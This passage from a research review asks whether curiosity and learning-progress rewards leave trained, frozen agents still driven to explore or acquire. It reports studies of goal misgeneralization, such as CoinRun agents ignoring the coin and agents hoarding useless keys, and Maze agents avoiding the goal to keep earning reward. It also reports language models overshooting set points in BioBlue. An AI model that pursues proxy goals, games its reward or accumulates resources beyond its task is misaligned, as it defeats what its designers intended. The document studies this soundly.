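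Novelty can also attract people even when it lowers their earnings. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (2025) describes an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which people could choose a familiar option that paid off 50% of the time or a new one that experience suggested would pay off only 20% of the time. They chose the new one in more than 40% of trials. Each choice took a single step, so the attraction of novelty does not depend on a long maze to search.

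The length of the maze may still matter, because it affects what people can notice about their own learning. Players of the guessing games can track their improvement through feedback after every guess, while people in the maze see no sign of progress until the goal appears. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people can sense progress before their performance changes, by using what they know about their actions and the environment. If so, a measure based only on scores would miss some of that progress.

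The models also differed in what they could distinguish. Ten and colleagues left novelty out of their main model because, in their game, it depended only on a person's past choices, so using it to explain later choices would have been circular. Progress still mattered when they added a term for familiarity. Modirshanechi and colleagues had no success rate to include, since most clicks in a maze are neither right nor wrong. They treat learning progress as related to information gain, but learning where a disk leads differs from getting better at a game.

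Even the two studies that found an effect of progress defined it differently. Poli and colleagues used signed progress, while Ten and colleagues used its absolute value. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) favour the absolute version and call for new experiments to distinguish between the competing interpretations.

The free-play studies are modest evidence for local satiation in people, since some players turn away from an activity when they stop improving at it. They don't test global satiation, where there is nothing left to learn, because every participant always had another character, monster or image to try.

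### What people cannot tell us about trained machines

Researchers studying people have to infer the reward from behaviour, whereas an engineer training an artificial agent knows the reward and observes the behaviour it produces. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their intrinsic-reward models, which have 27 adjustable parameters, as tools for summarising data, and say the models may not reflect how people actually think. A good fit shows that people behave somewhat like a novelty-seeking program, but not that a program trained on novelty would behave like people.

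People also keep learning throughout an experiment, whereas a frozen policy does not. Experiments on artificial policies are therefore needed to find out whether a frozen policy's behaviour fades.

According to *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (2026), people respond most strongly to moderate novelty, while many artificial rewards keep rising as novelty increases. A person might therefore turn away from something very novel that an artificial agent would keep exploring.

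Finally, these experiments measured exploration, not acquisition. Participants could earn a few francs, but they could not buy a better map, open up new territory or gain anything else that would have helped them explore. So the results do not show whether a person who loses interest in learning also stops wanting to acquire more.

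## Does the fading survive in what an artificial agent learns?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether agents trained on learning progress and then frozen stop exploring what they have mastered. There is a theoretical reason to doubt that they would, because a learning-progress reward depends on what the agent already knows, and many policies receive no information about that.

### What the reward depends on and what the policy sees

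Kim and colleagues set out the problem formally in their account of γ-Progress, which compares the current world model with a slowly updated older one. They begin with an ordinary state $s$, which covers the direction of the agent's gaze and the positions of the balls around it. They then define a larger, augmented state:

$$\bar s = (s, H, \theta)$$

Here $H$ is the history of everything the agent has observed and done, and $\theta$ stands for the current parameters of its world model. At each step the balls move, the history grows by one entry, and the learning algorithm updates the parameters to $\theta'$. The ideal reward for that step is

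$$r = \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta')$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error over everything it is supposed to learn. The state $s$ does not appear in this formula. An agent can look at the same ball from the same angle on two occasions, and earn a large reward on the first and nothing on the second.

Kim and colleagues define a policy as a function of $s$ alone, and their controller received only the last three observations. Such a policy cannot represent the rule "stop once this is mastered", because if the scene looks the same before and after mastery, each action has the same probability both times.

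Suppose a robot can either practise with a puzzle box or rest at each of 100 steps. The first ten practices each earn a reward of 1 for progress, later ones earn nothing, and every practice carries a penalty of 0.02. The box looks the same throughout. A policy with a record of past practices could practise ten times and then rest, for a total of 9.8. A policy whose only input is the box's appearance must use the same probability of practising at every step, so it is as likely to practise at step 100 as at step 1. With a probability of 0.2, it practises about 20 times and earns about 9.6, which is close to the best it can do.

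In this example, knowing when to stop is worth only 0.2, about 2% of the total, so even a policy that could learn to stop would gain little by doing so.

The rule such a policy learns instead depends on which visible cues accompanied progress in training. If the agent usually made progress behind closed doors, it may learn to open closed doors. If its observations show what it has encountered before, it may learn to approach unfamiliar things. While there is plenty to learn, either rule can earn nearly as much reward as seeking progress, but neither has a stopping point.

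Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, describe the same difficulty for count bonuses, the RND bonus and state entropy. They illustrate it with a reward that differs between odd and even steps. If moving left earns 1 on odd steps and moving right earns 1 on even steps, a policy whose input doesn't show whether the step is odd or even averages 0.5, however it mixes the two actions. With that information added to its input, the policy can earn 1 on every step.

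Creus Castanyer and colleagues' solution is to give the policy the numbers that determine the bonus, which for a count bonus are the visit counts themselves. They report that this improves exploration with count bonuses, pseudo-counts and state entropy. They were trying to make agents explore better, so we can't tell from their results whether agents also learned to stop exploring. But a policy that receives the counts can at least represent the rule "avoid places with high counts", and can keep following it after an engineer freezes the policy.

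The counter would have to keep running after the freeze. If an engineer removed it and fed the policy zeros, the policy would probably treat every place as unvisited. Learning progress is harder to supply as an input, because the reward depends on all the parameters of two neural networks. A short list of the model's recent errors on each ball might work instead.

### Four ways for the reward to end

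If the policy is still in training when the reward fades, its behaviour changes only if something favours a different behaviour. A common type of algorithm, the policy gradient, adjusts the policy's parameters $\phi$ by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_t (G_t - b_t)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the return after step $t$ and $b_t$ is the return the algorithm expected. An action that leads to more than the expected return becomes more likely. Once the robot has mastered the box, and if there is no penalty for practising, $G_t$ is zero whatever it does. The expected return soon falls to zero as well, and the update vanishes. The robot keeps practising on a fifth of its steps until random drift or another reward changes the habit. With the penalty of 0.02, practising is worse than resting, so training gradually removes it.

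Other algorithms learn an estimate of each action's value, usually written $Q$. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that an exploration bonus persists in this estimate. For example, if each new experience moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, an action with an estimate of 1 needs 22 unrewarded updates to fall below 0.1. If the agent stops trying an action and does not train on stored experience of it, the action keeps its old estimate.

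A frozen policy gets no updates, so it does not respond to mastery. The robot practises with probability 0.2 for as long as it runs, and its reward, if still computed, would total −0.4 every 100 steps. Freezing the policy while the robot is still making plenty of progress preserves the habit of exploring, but freezing it long after mastery, with a penalty in place, may produce a policy that has lost the habit everywhere, including in new worlds where there is something to learn.

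If a task takes ten practices to master, a policy with memory could do better than one without, because it could count its practices and stop at ten. To learn this, it needs training episodes long enough to reach mastery. If the task takes 1,000 practices to master and each episode allows only ten, the reward hardly changes within an episode, so the policy cannot learn to recognize when the reward has run out. The policy also usually starts each episode with an empty memory, so even a robot that has learned to stop after ten practices will do another ten in the next episode.

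A policy trained on episodic novelty therefore experiences a reward running out far more often than one trained on lifelong learning progress. A place stops being novel in every episode, whereas the agent masters the box only once. To train a policy that recognises mastery, a designer could reset the world model at the start of each episode, so that the agent goes from ignorance to mastery thousands of times.

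Some training systems use learning progress only to choose what the agent practises, as with the robotic-arm agent CURIOUS, so the fading happens entirely in the program that selects the goals. If an engineer deploys the policy without that program, it will pursue whatever goals it receives for as long as an operator keeps supplying new ones.

### What a perfect policy would do

Better memory does not help if the reward itself doesn't run out. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies policies that maximise their reward exactly and can use their whole history. In one example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the machine's display then stays off. In play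 mode, the display stays on and shows random digits and colours whose rules the agent already knows.

An agent loses nothing of value by inspecting, because it can still hear the alarm and could generate the display's random digits itself. Yet with a count bonus for rarely seen observations, every optimal policy skips the inspection if the agent has at least 64 steps. The same is true with a reward for surprising observations, at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Skipping the inspection keeps the display on, although the agent can learn nothing from it.

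In Viteri and colleagues' examples, some rewards for changes in belief also favour less informative policies. Undiscounted total information gain does not, if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a positive probability. So the choice between rewarding novelty and rewarding learning can affect behaviour under an optimal policy. Viteri and colleagues make no claim about how agents perform in training, and the policy a real algorithm finds may be far from optimal.

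### Exploring unseen levels

There is good evidence that a frozen policy can keep exploring without a reward. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained one group of agents to explore and another to win in games from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with computer-generated levels. They then tested both groups on levels that neither had seen.

The exploring agents had a coverage reward. The program shrank each picture from 64 × 64 to 21 × 21 pixels and found its second-nearest match among the earlier pictures in the same episode. The reward was the logarithm of the distance between the two pictures, so it was largest when an agent reached places unlike those it had already visited that episode.

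Zisselman and colleagues measured the generalisation gap, which is how much lower an agent's score is on unseen levels, as a share of its score in training. These are the gaps after training on 200 levels, averaged over four runs:

| Game | Trained to explore | Trained to win |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The 1.7% gap is probably too low. In a separate comparison of settings for Maze, with three runs each, using the second-nearest match again gave a gap of 7.7%, and other choices gave 12.7% to 19.7%. All of these are still far below 38.8%. The exploring agents had the smaller gap in every Procgen game except Ninja.

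Memory helped the exploring agents, especially in Maze. With it, they earned over 90% as much as a hand-written rule that follows the right-hand wall, and they covered everything reachable in about 70% of levels. Agents trained to win did worse on unseen levels of Maze and Jumper when given memory. In a related test, Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal, and trained an agent with memory to win on 128 mazes. It succeeded 85% of the time on those mazes but did only about as well as random play on new ones. It had apparently learned to work out which maze it was in and recall the route. The researchers suggest that exploration is harder to memorise because it is more varied than winning.

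They then combined the frozen exploring policy with ten networks trained to win. The networks voted on each move, and when too few agreed, the exploring policy took over for a few steps. This agent solved 83% of unseen mazes, compared with 66% for the best earlier method. When random actions replaced the exploring policy, the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.2 out of 10, so the policy had learned something more useful than random movement.

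*Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) similarly uses a frozen exploration policy to guide learning in new environments. It first trains the policy on counts of states and of changes to the environment. Both projects depend on the policy continuing to explore after the reward for exploring is gone.

Neither result shows that fading is lost, because neither involved a learning-progress reward. Zisselman and colleagues' coverage reward reset every episode, so training never gave their agents a reason to stop exploring a level permanently. They also tested the agents on new levels, where exploration is desirable, so the tests don't show whether the agents would explore a maze they already know.

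The exploring agents in Maze learned to avoid the goal because reaching it would end the episode and stop their reward. The frozen policy would keep avoiding the goal even though it no longer receives any reward. A progress reward would give an agent less reason to learn this habit late in training, but a policy frozen earlier could also have it.

A bonus that fades during training may produce a weaker explorer. *Explore-Go* (2024) trained a separate agent on the RND bonus and let it explore for up to 200 steps at the start of each Procgen episode, before the main agent took over. The main agent learned more slowly, partly because it trained on less data, and *Explore-Go* speculates that the exploring agent was not very good. This evidence is only indirect, because nobody has compared explorers trained on RND and on the coverage reward under the same conditions, and the two rewards differ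 in more ways than fading.

### When the bonus distorts the final policy

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent exploration bonus can also keep agents exploring places they already understand well when they should be working on their task.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tested the RND novelty bonus in a small 2D world. The agent sees a 5 × 5 patch around itself and earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a goal near the top of the map. Red dots appear along a corridor at the bottom, in new random places each episode, so the agent keeps earning the bonus for seeing them throughout training. Over five runs, agents trained on both the task reward and the bonus were distracted by the dots and scored worse on the task than agents trained on the task reward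 alone.

Chen and colleagues then compared the two approaches on 61 Atari games. The bonus helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge and hurt in James Bond. Across all the games, a run with the bonus had a 49% chance of beating a run without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52%.

Their own method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains one policy on both rewards and another on the task reward alone. It looks for a policy that satisfies

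$$\max_\pi J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

where $J_E$ is the expected task return and $J_{E+I}$ is the expected return from both rewards. In other words, the agent may explore only as long as this does not reduce its task score. When the policy trained on both rewards falls behind the one trained on the task, the program increases the weight on the task reward. With EIPO, the chance of beating a run without the bonus rose to 65%.

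In most games, the program shifted weight from exploring to the task as training went on. In Carnival, it shifted weight back to exploring towards the end, and the score jumped. Chen and colleagues also tried reducing the weight of the bonus on a fixed schedule. This worked better than ordinary RND, but EIPO still had a 59% chance of beating the fixed schedule.

These results make a reasonable case for letting the influence of a bonus fade before training ends, but they don't show that satiation is the right way to do it. A schedule reduces the bonus over time, and EIPO adjusts it according to the task score, so neither measures whether the agent has mastered anything. Chen and colleagues also took their scores from the last hundred episodes of training, when the bonus could still be affecting the policy. They did not freeze an agent after its bonus had run out and check whether it was still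 distracted.

### Learning the wrong goal

A trained policy may pursue something that was only correlated with the reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this goal misgeneralization and distinguishes it from incompetence, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal.

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports that agents consistently reach the coin in training, then completely ignore it when the tester puts it somewhere else. Going right had worked as well as going to the coin, so training did not favor either.

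*CoinRun* (2023) defines the failure formally. Let $R$ be the reward the designer intended. The agent's behaviour maximises both $R$ and some other reward $R'$ in the training environments, but only $R'$ in the new ones. For a curious agent, $R$ could be learning progress and $R'$ a reward for opening closed doors. The two rewards agree as long as there is something to learn behind every door.

In the CoinRun case, the tester has to change the level to make the two goals come apart. With learning progress, the world can stay exactly as it was. The agent's own learning changes the reward, and one day the same door leads to nothing new. (This counts as a failure only if opening doors has some drawback, since otherwise every policy earns zero.)

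An experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closest to the question of acquisition. In their game, agents need keys to open boxes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that, at test time, the trained policy competently collected many keys, although most were no longer useful for opening boxes. An agent that gathered tools or territory because they once led to learning could likewise keep gathering them after they stopped being useful.

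None of these agents had a curiosity reward, and the designers set up the tests so that the intended goal and its substitute would conflict. The tests show that the fading can be lost in this way, but not how often this would happen.

### Language models and set points

A stated limit does not guarantee restraint either. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models in simple simulated worlds for ten trials of 100 steps each. In some tests, the model had to hold a quantity near a set point, where too much was as bad as too little. In others, it had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balance two goals, each with diminishing returns.

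The models mostly kept to a single set point, but when given two they often overshot without limit. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that the models clearly understood the objectives and often behaved well for many steps before they went wrong. Some began to repeat their earlier pattern of actions, and others dropped one goal and maximised the other.

These failures suggest that giving an agent a limited objective may not limit its behaviour. The objective in these tests was explicit and the feedback was clear, whereas a frozen policy trained on learning progress may get no signal that it has reached the limit. But the models were not trained on a curiosity reward or on these tasks, so their failures cannot be habits left by a fading reward. Holding a quantity at a set point also differs from mastering a task, because the models had to keep adjusting the quantity and could not simply stop. The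 tests also covered only two models, and newer ones may do better.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would train agents on different exploration rewards, freeze them, and measure what they give up to keep exploring. The agents would need the same network, amount of training and task, such as collecting coins in a home room. In addition to the task reward, one group would receive a learning-progress reward, another a lifetime count bonus, and a third an episodic novelty reward. A control group would receive only the task reward.

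Each group should include policies that see only the current view, policies that also have memory, and policies that receive the world model's recent errors as an extra input. If the augmented-state argument is right, policies limited to the current view will behave the same in a familiar scene whether or not the world model has mastered it. If the fading survives in any of these policies, it should survive in those that receive the errors.

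A frozen policy no longer learns from penalties, so it can respond to one only if it learned what that penalty means during training. The doors out of the home room should therefore display a toll, in coins, that varies at random during training. There must be no coins outside, or the agent would have a financial reason to leave. After the freeze, researchers could raise the toll until the agent goes through a door only half the time, and take that toll as the agent's price for exploring.

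The researchers would then place the agents in four worlds that separate how familiar a world looks from how much it has to teach. The world model should predict only positions and movements, so that new colours add nothing to learn. The table gives the price one would expect under three accounts of what the policy has learned:

| World | It explores to learn | It explores what looks unfamiliar | It explores out of habit |
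|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered, with familiar colours | near zero | near zero | high |
| Mastered, with new colours | near zero | high | high |
| New rules, with familiar colours | high | near zero | high |
| New rules, with new colours | high | high | high |

The mastered world with new colours is the most informative of these, because progress and visual novelty give opposite predictions there. In the world with new rules and familiar colours, an agent that explores to learn needs a chance to notice the change, so the researchers should compare prices after a few free visits. The world model must also keep learning while the policy is frozen. Otherwise its errors in the new worlds would never fall, and an agent that had learned to stop exploring would have no signal to stop.

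Researchers should save each policy before its progress reward reaches zero, again soon afterwards, and again much later. An agent that refuses every toll in the mastered world after long training might be responding to mastery, or might only have learned that this particular world isn't worth a toll. Its behaviour in the new worlds would distinguish the two. Researchers should also check that all the agents explore new worlds about equally well when the doors have no toll, since an agent that never learned to explore would look satiated.

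The sample should consist of separate training runs, because we can learn little from a thousand episodes of one policy about how another would turn out. If prices vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 coins, about 16 runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 coins between two groups. Four rewards and three kinds of policy make 12 groups, or about 192 runs, which should be feasible in a small grid world.

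The same experiment could measure acquisition if some rooms needed keys. Once every room is open, more keys are useless, and researchers could put a toll on collecting them too. An agent might stop exploring when there is a toll but still accept one for spare keys, which the agents in Langosco and colleagues' game kept collecting.
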